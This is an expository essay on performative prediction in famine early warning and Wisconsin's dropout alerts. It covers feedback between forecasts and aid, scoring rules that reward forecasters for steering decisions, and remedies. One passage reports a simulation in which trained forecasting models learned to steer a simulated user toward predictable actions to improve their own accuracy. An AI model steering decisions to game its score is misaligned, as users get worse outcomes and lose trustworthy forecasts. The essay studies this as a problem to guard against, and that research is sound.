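Now suppose the agencies replace their old way of choosing districts with a trigger that releases aid when the model's forecast exceeds 0.5. The forecast is 0.30 in each of 100 drought districts, so none receives aid, and about 70 have an emergency instead of 30. The model was accurate about the past, but drought had led to fairly few emergencies only because agencies had been sending aid to drought districts.

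*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes the same pattern in hospitals. A model identifies patients who are likely to be readmitted, staff give them extra care after discharge, and fewer of them return. A new model trained on those patients' data can learn that their symptoms carry little risk, and the hospital might then stop the extra care that prevented readmissions.

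AHEAD could develop the same fault in places like Akobo. Kjærum and Madsen assume that the relationship between displacement and conditions such as conflict is constant across time and place. If talks succeed every time raids increase, the records will contain more and more raids that nobody fled from. One activation hardly affects the data, but several years of activations in seven countries might.

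### Retraining, stability and optimality

The obvious response is to retrain the model once its forecasts go wrong. In the example, suppose researchers retrain it each season on the results of the season before:

| Season | Forecast | Districts aided | Emergencies among 100 districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | None | 80 | 30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 70 |
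| 4 | 0.70 | 100 | 20 |

The forecast is wrong in every season and the cycle never ends. Emergencies average 45 a season, up from 30 before the agencies had a model. Training on all past seasons together doesn't help. The forecast then settles near 0.5, where it keeps crossing the trigger, and emergencies average about 50 a season.

Research on performative prediction gives precise terms for what has gone wrong. An ordinary test measures a model's average error on data that already exist. Performative risk is its average error on the data that appear once people use it:

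$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model, $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of outcomes that results from using it, and $\ell$ is the error on one case $z$. The forecast of 0.30 has an ordinary risk of 0.21 on the old records and a performative risk of 0.37.

Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish two goals for such a model. It is *performatively stable* if it is already the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. Under the trigger, no single forecast for the 100 districts is stable. The optimal forecast is 0.50, which releases no aid and is also what a forecaster paid by the score would publish.

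When agencies scale their aid to the forecast, a forecast of 0.47 is stable, meaning that it matches the outcome it produces. Retraining from 0.30 gives 0.55, 0.43 and 0.49, and eventually settles at 0.47. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that retraining reaches a stable model when the error measure is well behaved and outcomes respond smoothly enough to the forecast. If the agencies instead raise aid from nothing at a forecast of 0.4 to its full level at 0.6, a stable forecast still exists at about 0.49, but the response is so steep that retraining from 0.30 jumps between 0.70 and 0.20, as it did under the trigger.

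Neither goal includes reducing hunger. In a harsher drought, the risk might be 0.9 without aid and 0.4 with full aid, with agencies again scaling aid to the forecast. The stable forecast is then 0.60, which leads to about 60 emergencies in 100 districts. The optimal forecast is 0.575, which leads to about 61, so the more accurate forecast leaves slightly more people in an emergency. It is more accurate because outcomes are easier to predict when their probability is further from one half, and a lower forecast reduces aid, which pushes the risk up and away from one half.

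An optimal model is also hard to find. Researchers can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data its use produced. To check whether it is optimal, they have to compare it with every alternative on the data each alternative would have produced. For food aid, that means either letting bad models decide who gets food or simulating how hunger responds to aid, which requires knowledge the original model lacked.

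### Adding aid as an input

Researchers can give the model that information by including past aid among its inputs. In the example, it would learn to forecast 0.2 for aided drought districts and 0.7 for unaided ones. An agency could then check the forecast without aid before deciding whether to send any, and the trigger would work. Kehrenberg and colleagues similarly suggest that banks, whose higher interest rates can cause the defaults they fear, forecast default separately for each interest rate.

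The remedy depends on accurate aid records, and small gaps in them can cause large errors. Suppose agencies helped 80 of 100 drought districts, but the records miss 20 of those 80. The records then list 40 districts as unaided. Emergencies occurred in 14 of the 20 that really had no aid and in 4 of the 20 that did have it. The model therefore estimates a risk of 18 in 40, or 0.45, for districts without aid. That is below the trigger, so agencies send no aid and the risk returns to 0.7, even though the records were right for 80 of the 100 districts.

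Such gaps are realistic, as the dispute over food trucks in Gaza showed. A record may also give the tonnage sent to a region but not which districts received it, or leave out food brought by neighbours and traders.

Even perfect records are misleading if agencies send aid to the worst places, as they should. Suppose that 50 of 100 drought districts are in a severe condition that the model's data don't capture. Their risk of an emergency is 0.85 without aid and 0.35 with it. In the other 50, the risk is 0.55 without aid and 0.05 with it, so aid lowers the risk by 0.5 everywhere. Agencies help all 50 severe districts and 30 of the milder ones. Emergencies then occur in 55 percent of unaided districts and 24 percent of aided ones, so the model estimates that aid lowers the risk by only 0.31. If convoys can reach only the milder districts, the bias reverses and aid looks more effective than it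 is.

Adding more data on severity reduces this bias, but only for conditions that someone measured. Aid workers often choose districts based on phone calls and local reports that never enter a dataset. And if agencies have helped every district in severe drought, the records contain no examples of severe drought without aid. The model will still produce an estimate for that case, but by extrapolating from milder droughts. This problem is called a lack of overlap, where overlap means that similar cases are sometimes acted on and sometimes not.

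Researchers could also correct the outcomes by training a model on the worse phase that analysts expected without aid, wherever FEWS NET's maps carry an exclamation mark. This would keep the model from treating a well-aided drought as harmless. But the model would then learn the analysts' judgement of what aid achieved, and its test score would measure how well it reproduced that judgement.

### Past test scores and falling budgets

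Researchers usually test a model on years that they left out of its training. This detects a model that has merely memorised its data, but it does not detect the problem with aid if agencies were equally generous in the years left out. In the example, the forecast of 0.30 would do well in every such test. It gets worse only when aid falls:

| Drought districts that get aid | Emergencies among 100 districts | Brier score of a 0.30 forecast | Brier score of a 0.70 forecast |
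|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (the training years) | 30 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 40% | 50 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| None | 70 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

A change in aid can make a forecast wrong even if no one uses the model. If donors halve their budgets for unrelated reasons, the forecast becomes too low everywhere that depended on their aid.

Budget cuts also make the model's ranking of districts dangerous. Suppose that district A has regular droughts and reliable aid, and its recorded risk is 0.2. District B has fewer droughts and no aid, and its risk is 0.35. An agency that used the model to decide where to cut aid would cut it in A. A's risk would then rise by 0.5, to 0.7, while moving the aid to B could lower B's risk by at most 0.35. The model ranked the districts correctly by recorded risk, but the agency needed to know how much aid lowers the risk in each.

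A model can even score well because of harm it causes. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that predict which patients will die. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from patients with a poor forecast, who then die, and the deaths count as correct predictions. An agency that stopped helping the districts with the worst forecasts could make a hunger model look accurate in the same way.

It is more useful to score a model separately on past data from districts that got little aid and from districts whose aid was suddenly cut. In the example, the forecast of 0.30 would fail both tests, because about 70 percent of those districts had emergencies. The tests are not conclusive, since places without aid often differ in other ways, such as being too dangerous for convoys. But if a model forecasts low risk where aid was generous and greatly underestimates risk where aid was scarce, agencies should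 not use it to decide where to stop aid.

The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026 have created many such cases. But they have also reduced the surveys needed to score them, so some districts that lost aid may have no reliable record of what happened next.

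## Scoring rules for forecasts with and without action

A forecaster who gives two probabilities for a district, one if aid arrives and one if it doesn't, does not have to guess what donors will do. Scorers wait to see whether aid arrives, then score the probability for that case and ignore the other.

A pair of forecasts, one with action and one without, can be correct only under two conditions. Even when a correct pair exists, scoring only one of the forecasts gives forecasters a reason to misreport the other.

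### When a pair can be correct

The aid has to carry the whole of the forecast's effect. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $A$ the action and $\text{do}(F)$ the act of publishing forecast $F$. Boeken and colleagues call the target "forecast-invariant" if

$$P(Y \mid A, \text{do}(F)) = P(Y \mid A),$$

which means that once we know what aid arrived, the chance of an emergency is the same whatever the forecaster published. They prove that if all we know is which things influence which, only this property guarantees that a correct pair exists.

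Scoring rules for forecasts with and without action can fail when the condition is loosely worded. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast of lunch at each nearby restaurant but does not name the dish. A gloomy forecast for one restaurant can still push the professor towards a cheap dish there. "With aid" is just as loose if it covers anything from a tenth of a district's people to all of them. An alarming forecast may then bring more aid within that category, so the correct number for "with aid" depends on the forecast. Forecasters can use a narrower range, such as aid for 40 to 60 percent of people.

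Forecasters can also condition on traders' reactions by giving separate probabilities for aid with high grain prices and aid with normal prices. But the number of cases grows quickly, and if aid itself lowers prices, comparing cases with the same price leaves out part of the aid's effect.

The other condition is that nothing else influences both the aid and the outcome. Sending aid to the worst-off places violates this condition. Suppose 50 of 100 districts are in a severe state, with a risk of 0.9 without aid and 0.6 with it. In the other 50, the risk is 0.3 without aid and 0.1 with it. Donors help the 50 severe districts, where aid reduces the risk most. Emergencies then strike 60 percent of the aided districts and 30 percent of the unaided ones, even though aid lowers the risk in both groups.

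A forecaster who cannot tell the two kinds of district apart gets the best expected score by publishing a risk of 0.3 without aid and 0.6 with it for all 100 districts. Anyone who takes the difference as the effect of aid will conclude that aid doubles the risk. The true average risks are 0.60 without aid and 0.35 with it, but a forecaster who published them would score worse by about 0.06 in the aided districts and 0.09 in the unaided ones.

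The best-scoring pair also depends on which districts donors choose to aid. If they extend aid to 30 of the milder districts, the share of aided districts with emergencies falls from 60 to 41 percent, although the aid works as well as before. If the forecast prompted the extension, it changed the rate it was meant to predict.

Forecasters can solve this by publishing one pair of forecasts for severe districts and another for milder ones. Boeken and colleagues show that their results also hold for forecasts that depend on measured conditions. This approach works only if the forecaster knows every factor that both guided the donors and affects hunger. Boeken and colleagues also concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

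Where it does hold, forecasting pairs would also stop the seasonal swings that retraining a single-number forecast model can cause. Boeken and colleagues prove that a model of the pair reaches the correct forecast in one round of retraining and stays there, given enough data and as long as every case keeps some chance of each action.

### The reward for exaggerating

Suppose an emergency does 100 units of harm, aid costs 50 units, and a district's risk of an emergency is 0.5 without aid and 0.1 with it. Aid would prevent 40 units of harm on average, which is less than it costs, so the agency should save its money for a district where aid would prevent more harm.

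An honest forecaster publishes an emergency risk of 0.5 without aid and 0.1 with it. The agency sends nothing, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. A forecaster who publishes 0.7 and 0.1 makes the aid look worth 60, so the agency sends it. The expected score improves to 0.09, because a risk of 0.1 is much easier to forecast than a risk of 0.5. About one district in ten then has an emergency, as this forecaster predicted, but nobody can check the 0.7 because no district went without aid.

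Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm introduced this problem in their 2010 work on decision rules. In their example, a decision-maker wants a good outcome and must choose between an action that gives a 0.5 chance of it and one that gives a 0.25 chance. An expert who reports 0.2 for the better action steers the decision-maker to the worse one. Boeken and colleagues calculate that this improves the expert's expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.19.

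The incentive can also work against aid. Suppose the risk in a much worse district is 0.95 without aid and 0.5 with it, and aid costs 20.

| True risk without and with aid | Forecast | What the agency does | Expected Brier score | Expected cost to the agency, including harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.1 (aid costs 50) | 0.5 and 0.1 | Sends nothing | 0.25 | 50 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 (aid costs 50) | 0.7 and 0.1 | Sends aid | 0.09 | 60 |
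| 0.95 and 0.5 (aid costs 20) | 0.95 and 0.5 | Sends aid | 0.25 | 70 |
| 0.95 and 0.5 (aid costs 20) | 0.95 and 0.9 | Sends nothing | 0.05 | 95 |

The forecaster in the last row claims that aid would hardly help. The agency believes this, and 95 of every 100 such districts have an emergency instead of 50. The forecaster gets the best score in the table because a near-certain emergency is easier to predict than one that aid might prevent.

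This problem can arise even when forecasters aren't scheming to improve their scores, and it isn't an account of how FEWS NET's analysts behave, since they are not paid by their Brier scores. Hudson lists economic competition among the pressures that can produce forecasts that influence outcomes in this way. If an agency renews the contract of whichever team has the best record, teams that happen to exaggerate in the direction that improves their record will tend to keep their contracts, even if they are sincere.

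### Why no ordinary scoring rule fixes this

A different scoring rule of the same kind would not help, according to a theorem by Boeken and colleagues. Write $\bar S(f,p)$ for the expected score of a forecaster who reports $f$ when the true probability is $p$, with lower scores better. For the Brier score this is $(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. Suppose there are two probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$, and a wrong forecast $f \neq p_1$, such that

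$$\bar S(p_1,p_1) < \bar S(f,p_1) < \bar S(p_0,p_0).$$

A forecaster can get a better expected score by being slightly wrong about an easy case than by being right about a hard one. As a result, for some ways donors could respond to forecasts, a wrong pair of forecasts (one with action, one without) has a better expected score than the correct pair. The error can even be in the forecast for the case that occurs, which scorers can check against the outcome.

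Suppose the risk is 0.5 without aid and 0.1 with it, and let $f = 0.2$. The three scores are then 0.09, 0.10 and 0.25, so the Brier score meets the condition. Suppose also that donors look only at the forecast with aid, and ignore any district where that risk is below 0.2 because it seems safe. If the forecaster reports both risks honestly, donors send no aid and the expected score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports the risk with aid as 0.2, donors send aid and the expected score is 0.10. The forecaster is better off with the false report, even though the survey results will show that 0.2 was too high.

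*Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) gives an example in which a small distortion improves the forecaster's score. The true probabilities of the outcome under the two actions are 0.5 and 0.25, and reporting them correctly leads to the first action, whose outcome is harder to predict. Reporting 0.4 for both leads to the second action instead and improves the expected score from 0.25 to 0.21 (lower is better).

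The theorem covers both donors whose response is fixed and donors who choose at random, giving every action some chance, so randomizing alone does not make an ordinary scoring rule safe. It shows that no single ordinary rule is safe for every way donors might decide, but not that every donor creates the problem. It also does not rule out rules designed for a known way of deciding, or rules that use more information than one forecast and one outcome.

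If there is only one forecaster and the agency always takes the action that looks best on the forecast, no scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about the action the agency did not take. For example, if the agency would send the same aid to a district whether the forecast probability of a crisis without aid was 0.7 or 0.9, it would observe the same outcome either way, so scorers could not tell which forecast was more accurate.

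### Paying forecasters by the result

One remedy is to stop scoring accuracy and pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the agency. If $y$ is 1 when an emergency happens and $a$ is 1 when the agency sends aid, the payment is

$$U = -(100y + 50a)$$

plus a fixed fee, using the costs from the first example. The honest forecaster expects $-50$ and the one who exaggerates expects $-60$, so exaggeration no longer pays. In the severe district, where aid costs 20, claiming that aid is useless changes the expected payment from $-70$ to $-95$.

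Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, compare this to giving a consultant shares in the company that the consultant advises. They also show how to learn what the forecaster expects, by selling the shares at a rising price. Put the agency's result on a scale from 1 (no emergency and no spending) to 0 (an emergency despite the aid). A forecaster who recommends no aid in the first district expects a result of 0.67. Offer shares that pay out this result, the first at almost nothing and the last at a price of 1. A forecaster who expects $\mu$ and buys a quantity $q$ expects to earn

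$$\mu q - \tfrac{1}{2}q^2,$$

which is largest at $q=\mu$. The forecaster therefore buys two thirds of the shares and so reveals the expected result. Recommending aid would lower that result to 0.60 and the expected earnings from 0.22 to 0.18.

A rule that always rewards the best recommendation lets the agency learn little else. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a rule can strictly reward honesty about only the expected result of that recommendation. The agency can calculate the chance of an emergency from this result when there are two outcomes and a known cost, but not when there are five IPC phases, since a high chance of Phase 4 and a smaller chance of Phase 5 might give the same expected result. The forecaster also has no particular reason to be accurate about the district's risk without aid, as long as the recommendation is right.

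Boeken and colleagues add a small reward for accuracy to the payment:

$$S = U + \Delta \cdot S',$$

where $S'$ is an ordinary score for the forecast of the chosen action, and both $U$ and $S'$ run from 0 to 1 with higher better. The weight $\Delta$ has to be smaller than the difference in expected result between any two actions, or the forecaster will again steer the agency towards the predictable one. In the first district the results are 0.67 and 0.60, so $\Delta$ has to be below 0.07. If some districts are close to a tie, the safe weight is close to zero, and the agency needs to know how close the ties are before it has the forecast.

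For famine, the agency has to put a number on the harm of an emergency relative to the cost of aid, so agencies with different values would pay the same forecaster differently. Hudson objects that decision-makers often cannot specify their values this fully, and that outcomes can affect their ability to report honestly. The second concern applies to famine because FEWS NET makes both the projections and the later assessments used to score them. Paying it by results would reward it for recording fewer emergencies, so someone else would have to make the assessments. The payment also depends heavily on luck, since good rain raises it whatever the forecast was.

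If several forecasters take part, Oesterheld and Conitzer's results imply that none should be able to "short-sell" the shares, that is, bet on a bad outcome. A forecaster who had made such a bet would profit from recommending the wrong action.

### Weighting by the chance of the action

Another remedy keeps the Brier score but makes rare cases count for more. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, divide the score by the probability of the action that occurred:

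$$S = \frac{(f_a - y)^2}{P(a)}.$$

If a district has a 90 percent chance of aid and a 10 percent chance of none, a score without aid gets a weight of 10 and a score with aid gets a weight of about 1.1. With true risks of 0.5 and 0.1, the honest forecaster expects

$$0.9 \times \frac{0.09}{0.9} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.25}{0.1} = 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34.$$

The probabilities cancel, so the expected score would still be 0.34 if the chance of aid were 50 percent, and the forecaster gains nothing by changing that chance. Publishing 0.7 for the risk without aid raises the expected score to 0.38 at any chance of aid. Exaggeration now worsens the expected score by the same amount as it would if scorers could always see both outcomes.

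Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring rule for forecasts with and without action can strictly reward honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts. An agency that always sends aid above a trigger does not meet this condition. To meet it, the agency would have to leave some districts above the trigger without aid, chosen by a lottery whose odds it knows. Hudson doubts that decision-makers can commit to a random chance of taking an action they think very bad, and leaving a district in danger without food is such an action.

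An agency that held the lottery would still get noisy scores. In an unaided district, the honest forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25, or 2.5 after weighting. The exaggerated forecast of 0.7 has a weighted score of 0.9 if an emergency follows and 4.9 if none does. Since emergencies strike half of these districts, the exaggerated forecast scores better than the honest one half the time. The average difference between the two forecasters' scores would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 1,000 districts, about 100 of them unaided.

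Lowering the chance of going without aid to 1 percent would leave fewer people without it but raise the weight to 100. Chen and colleagues show that the agency's maximum possible payment grows without limit as that chance approaches zero.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests a way to avoid choosing actions by lottery. Forecasters predict something observable that stands in for the consequences of each action, and the agency scores those predictions and decides however it likes. Rainfall or river levels would suit this, because gauges record them whether or not aid arrives. But these scores cover only the part of the forecast that aid does not affect, so a forecaster could score well on rainfall and still be badly wrong about how many families a drought would push into Phase 4.

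Scorers can also apply the weights afterwards, to aid that donors allocated in the ordinary way, by estimating how likely each district was to be left out. Return to the 100 districts in which severe ones have a risk of 0.9 without aid and milder ones 0.3. Suppose agencies help 40 of the 50 severe districts and 10 of the 50 milder ones:

| | Unaided districts | Emergencies among them | Chance of being left out | Weight | Weighted districts | Weighted emergencies |
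|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10 | 9 | 0.2 | 5 | 50 | 45 |
| Milder | 40 | 12 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 50 | 15 |

In the raw record, 21 of 50 unaided districts (42 percent) had emergencies. Weighting changes this to 60 of 100, the true average risk without aid. The same weights give the Brier score that a forecast of the risk without aid would have received if no district had been aided. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) describes an estimator of this kind for people who may or may not follow a course of treatment, and calls the result a counterfactual Brier score.

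This avoids the need for a lottery, but the estimated chances of receiving aid have to reflect everything that affected both the aid and the risk. If donors judged severity from unrecorded phone calls, scorers would give all 50 unaided districts the same weight and still get 42 percent. If agencies helped every severe district, there would be no unaided severe districts to weight, and no formula could supply the missing outcomes without aid.

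### Subtracting the unavoidable error

Forecasters have an incentive to steer the agency because some outcomes are harder to predict than others, even for a perfect forecaster. Boeken and colleagues subtract the unavoidable error, $p(1-p)$ for a true risk $p$, from the expected Brier score. This leaves the squared gap between the forecast and the true risk, called the divergence. A correct forecast then has an expected score of zero whether the risk is 0.5 or 0.1, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the agency toward an action that changes the risk from one to the other.

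Scorers don't know $p$, so they have to estimate the unavoidable error from outcomes. They take the actions one at a time. If $m$ districts had the same action, the forecast for that action was $f$, and an emergency happened in a share $r$ of them, the estimate of the divergence is

$$(f-r)^2-\frac{r(1-r)}{m-1}.$$

Scorers then average the estimates for the different actions, weighting each action by its number of cases. The formula needs at least two cases for each action that occurs, because with one case it divides by zero.

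With exactly two cases it reduces to $(f-y_1)(f-y_2)$, the product of the two errors. Suppose two districts get aid and the true risk in each is 0.1:

| Emergencies in the two districts | Probability | Score of a 0.1 forecast | Score of a 0.3 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| One | 0.18 | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Expected score | | 0 | 0.04 |

A single result is weak evidence of which forecast is correct. If exactly one district has an emergency, the wrong forecast scores better. But on average the correct forecast scores 0 and the wrong one scores 0.04, the square of its error of 0.2. Boeken and colleagues point out that the noise in single results does not affect the incentive, which depends only on the average score.

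The two cases have to be comparable, however, because the formula treats all cases under one action as having the same risk. Suppose two districts have risks of 0 and 0.2, and a forecaster who cannot distinguish them gives 0.1 to both. The expected score is $(0.1-0)(0.1-0.2) = -0.01$, which is better than the zero that a perfect forecaster would expect. Forecasts for rivers or for large numbers of similar districts may come close enough to meeting this requirement. A projection of Famine in a single city such as Baidoa does not, because no other city is comparable.

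The method also removes the reward for exaggerating without penalizing it. In the district with risks of 0.5 and 0.1, a forecaster who publishes a risk of 0.7 without aid gets the aid sent and expects a score of zero, the same as an honest one. Forecasters may have other reasons to want the aid sent, such as sympathy for the district or an employer that raises money from warnings. The score discourages them from exaggerating only if some comparable districts go without aid.

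### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's remedy needs neither a lottery nor a value for harm. At least two forecasters publish pairs, and each one's score is the difference between their own score and the average of their rivals'. For forecaster $i$ among $n$, when the agency takes action $a$,

$$S_i = s(p_{i,a}) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} s(p_{j,a}),$$

where $s$ is an ordinary proper score for the forecast of that action. If the agency moves to an action with more predictable outcomes, everyone's ordinary score improves by the same unavoidable amount, and the differences stay as they were.

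The agency also needs a rule for when forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, it believes the most hopeful forecast for each action and then picks the best action. Suppose one forecaster publishes 0.7 without aid and 0.1 with aid for the first district, and a rival publishes the true values, 0.5 and 0.1. The agency believes the 0.5 and sends no aid, so the exaggerated 0.7 is scored against what happens, which it would not have been if the agency had sent aid. Its expected Brier score is 0.29, which is 0.04 worse than the rival's 0.25.

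If both forecasters publish 0.7, the agency sends aid and the forecasters tie. But either one could then switch to 0.5, stop the aid and win by 0.04, so the shared exaggeration should not last. Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing their report, the agency takes its preferred action and every forecaster gives an honest forecast for that action. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those in which one forecaster's gain is another's loss can achieve this.

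The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but no one forecasting hunger does. Suppose a district's risk of an emergency is 0.7 without aid and 0.1 with it, and aid is worth sending at a cost of 50. One forecaster publishes those risks, while another sincerely believes that the risk without aid is 0.5. An optimistic agency believes the second forecaster and sends nothing. The mistaken forecaster will lose points, but 70 of every 100 such districts will have had an emergency instead of 10. Aid agencies therefore have good reason not to always believe the more reassuring warning.

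Hudson acknowledges that optimism can be hard to commit to and shows that averaging works for two forecasters if the agency's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. This result still assumes that both forecasters know the truth. In another variant, the agency deliberately takes an action that forecasters disagree about. This rewards honesty on every action, but even small errors in the forecasts make the choice of action effectively random.

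The experimental support comes from a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which a "user" chose actions based on a model's forecasts. Hudson trained some models in the ordinary way, so that training took account of how their forecasts influenced the choice. These models became the most accurate for the actions the user took, because they steered the user to predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions fell after an early rise, and the user's results stopped improving. Models trained against a copy of themselves grew more accurate on both measures, and the user's results kept improving. Competition also removed the steering from models that had already learned it. The mechanism therefore works in a setting built to test it, including when the competing forecasts differ somewhat, but nobody has shown that it works for forecasters with different evidence about a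 real crisis.

### Conditional questions on forecasting platforms

Some forecasting platforms already collect and score forecasts in pairs, one for if a condition is met and one for if it is not. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives an example in which forecasters put the chance that the market value of Google's owner, Alphabet, would fall below $1 trillion at 56 percent if Microsoft's Bing reached 5 percent of the search market, and 44 percent if it did not. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true.

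Conditional prediction markets, where people trade contracts on the outcome, work in a similar way. In an example from *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, someone buys a contract for $0.12. If the condition fails, the buyer gets the $0.12 back. Otherwise, the contract pays $1 or nothing, depending on the outcome.

In September 2022, a platform could have asked two questions about whether the IPC would classify Famine in Baidoa by the end of the year, one if food aid reached at least half the population from October to December and one if it did not. Aid reached about 94 percent, so the platform would have cancelled the second question. Forecasters who were sure that Famine would follow a collapse in aid, as analysts had claimed, would have received no score for that forecast.

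A conditional probability can also be the wrong quantity for making a decision. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* raises this objection to futarchy, a proposal to choose policies using conditional prediction markets. It argues that a conditional probability describes what to expect after *observing* that the condition holds, while a decision-maker wants to know what would happen after *making* it hold. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives the example of a market on whether the United States would suffer a nuclear attack if Hillary Clinton became president. In the example, whether Kim Jong-Un still led North Korea affected both the election and the danger of attack. Voters would learn nothing about the effect of electing Clinton from the market's conditional probability of one in three, even if it were perfectly accurate.

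For Famine, conditional forecasts can understate or overstate the benefit of aid, as can models trained on past aid. Forecasters will give a higher risk with aid than without it if donors favour the worst places, and a lower one if convoys can move only when fighting dies down. Either answer may be correct for the question asked. Metaculus notes that parent and child questions may be linked by cause and effect or by a shared cause, so users who want the effect of aid have to work out which applies.

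A volunteer forecaster on a public platform can rarely change an agency's decision, so the incentive to steer it is probably weak. It would grow if donors began to act on the platform's prices. Chen and colleagues describe a manager who uses two markets to choose between developers A and B. The prices give A a 60 percent chance of finishing on time and B an 80 percent chance. A trader who believes the correct figures are 70 and 80 percent can profit only by correcting A's price, and only if the manager hires A. The trader therefore has a reason to push B's price below 70 percent so that the manager hires A, although B is the better choice. Likewise, a trader with private knowledge of how a district would fare without aid can profit from it only if no aid is sent.

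### What famine forecasters could adopt

FEWS NET uses exclamation marks to show where aid is keeping the phase down, which is already close to publishing paired forecasts with and without aid. Its analysts could attach a probability to each forecast, for example a 25 percent chance of Phase 4 or worse with aid and 70 percent without it. They would also need to state the aid as a range of coverage and name in advance the source that scorers will use to measure it. None of this requires new surveys, and after the next assessment scorers could grade the forecast whose condition was met.

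People should use those scores to learn about the forecasts, not to decide anyone's pay or contract, because forecasters who give both numbers have a reason to exaggerate once money depends on the scores. Scorers should also keep the results with and without aid separate. If most districts got aid, forecasters may look good overall even when the few districts without it show that their forecasts without aid were consistently too high.

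A second team could publish pairs of forecasts, with and without aid, for the same areas and dates, and scorers could report the difference between the teams. FEWS NET and the IPC already cover many of the same districts of Somalia, but they would have to agree on a common period, and an independent assessor would have to determine the outcomes. If the teams disagreed about the risk without aid, donors could ask both for their evidence, even without adopting Hudson's optimistic rule.

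Forecasters could also add projections over periods too short for new aid to affect the outcome. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters in Germany and Poland who used only short horizons, over which policy changes would have little effect on the numbers. A two-week hunger forecast issued alongside a four-month one would test how well analysts understand current conditions, though it would come too late to prevent much hunger.

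Other methods need records that agencies do not usually keep. To weight scores afterwards, scorers would have to know how likely each district was to get aid and what the deciding officials knew about the district. Agencies could start recording this at once by having officials write down, before each allocation, which districts they considered, what evidence they used and how likely each district was to be chosen. Agencies would also have to list deliveries by district, since a regional total does not show whether to score a district's forecast with aid or its forecast without aid.

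The outcome without aid is the hardest to obtain because agencies try hardest to reach the districts with a high forecast risk, which matter most. Nobody can check whether a forecast of 70 percent without aid should have been 50 percent unless some comparable districts received no aid, whether because of a lottery, a budget limit or an arbitrary cut-off.

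## Wisconsin's school dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which flagged pupils who seemed unlikely to finish high school on time. An alert that gets a pupil effective help prevents the failure it predicts, just as a famine warning that brings food does. But Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each year group, so researchers could estimate what would have happened without an alert by comparing flagged pupils with very similar ones who fell just outside the arbitrary cut-off.

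### How accurate the alerts were

DEWS used more than 40 facts about each pupil, such as test scores, family income and school size, to estimate the chance of graduating on time. It sorted pupils into low, moderate and high risk. About two-thirds of districts logged on each year. School counsellors mostly used the eighth-grade results (ages 13 to 14) to decide which new high school pupils to look at first. The department advised schools to start with the high-risk group but did not require it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what schools then did for the pupils.

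Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 eighth graders from four cohorts to graduation.

| Alert | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11% | Just under 70% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | 83% | Nearly 97% |

DEWS ranked pupils well. Given one pupil who graduated on time and one who did not, it gave the on-time graduate a better score about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

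The scores were poor as probabilities, though, because they understated pupils' chances of graduating. White pupils with an 80 percent graduation rate had scores of around 0.35, while non-white pupils with the same rate had scores nearer 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached the white pupils first, although both groups were equally at risk.

### Comparing pupils on either side of the line

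Successful alerts could in principle explain why pupils did better than their scores predicted. To test this, Perdomo and colleagues used the department's rule for turning scores into alerts. The department added a margin of error to each score and subtracted it to get an upper and a lower figure. The margin was about 0.03 for most pupils. Pupils were high risk if the upper figure was below 0.785, low risk if the lower figure was above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise. The line between high and moderate risk therefore fell at a score of about 0.755.

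A pupil with a score of 0.754 and a pupil with 0.756 have almost the same chance of graduating, but only the first gets a high-risk alert. If the alert does nothing, graduation rates should change smoothly across the line. A sudden jump there would be evidence that the alert matters. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It estimates

$$\tau = E[\,Y(\text{high}) - Y(\text{moderate}) \mid u = 0.785\,],$$

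where $u$ is the upper figure and $Y(\text{high})$ is 1 if the pupil would graduate on time after a high-risk alert and 0 if not.

Perdomo and colleagues kept only pupils within 0.01 of the cut-off, in districts that logged on at least once a year. On each side they fitted a straight line relating graduation to the score, rather than just comparing averages, because pupils with lower scores are less likely to graduate anyway. They then extended both lines to the cut-off and measured the gap between them. They did the same at the cut-off between low and moderate risk.

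| Change of label | Pupils compared | Estimated rise in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | 4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | 2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |

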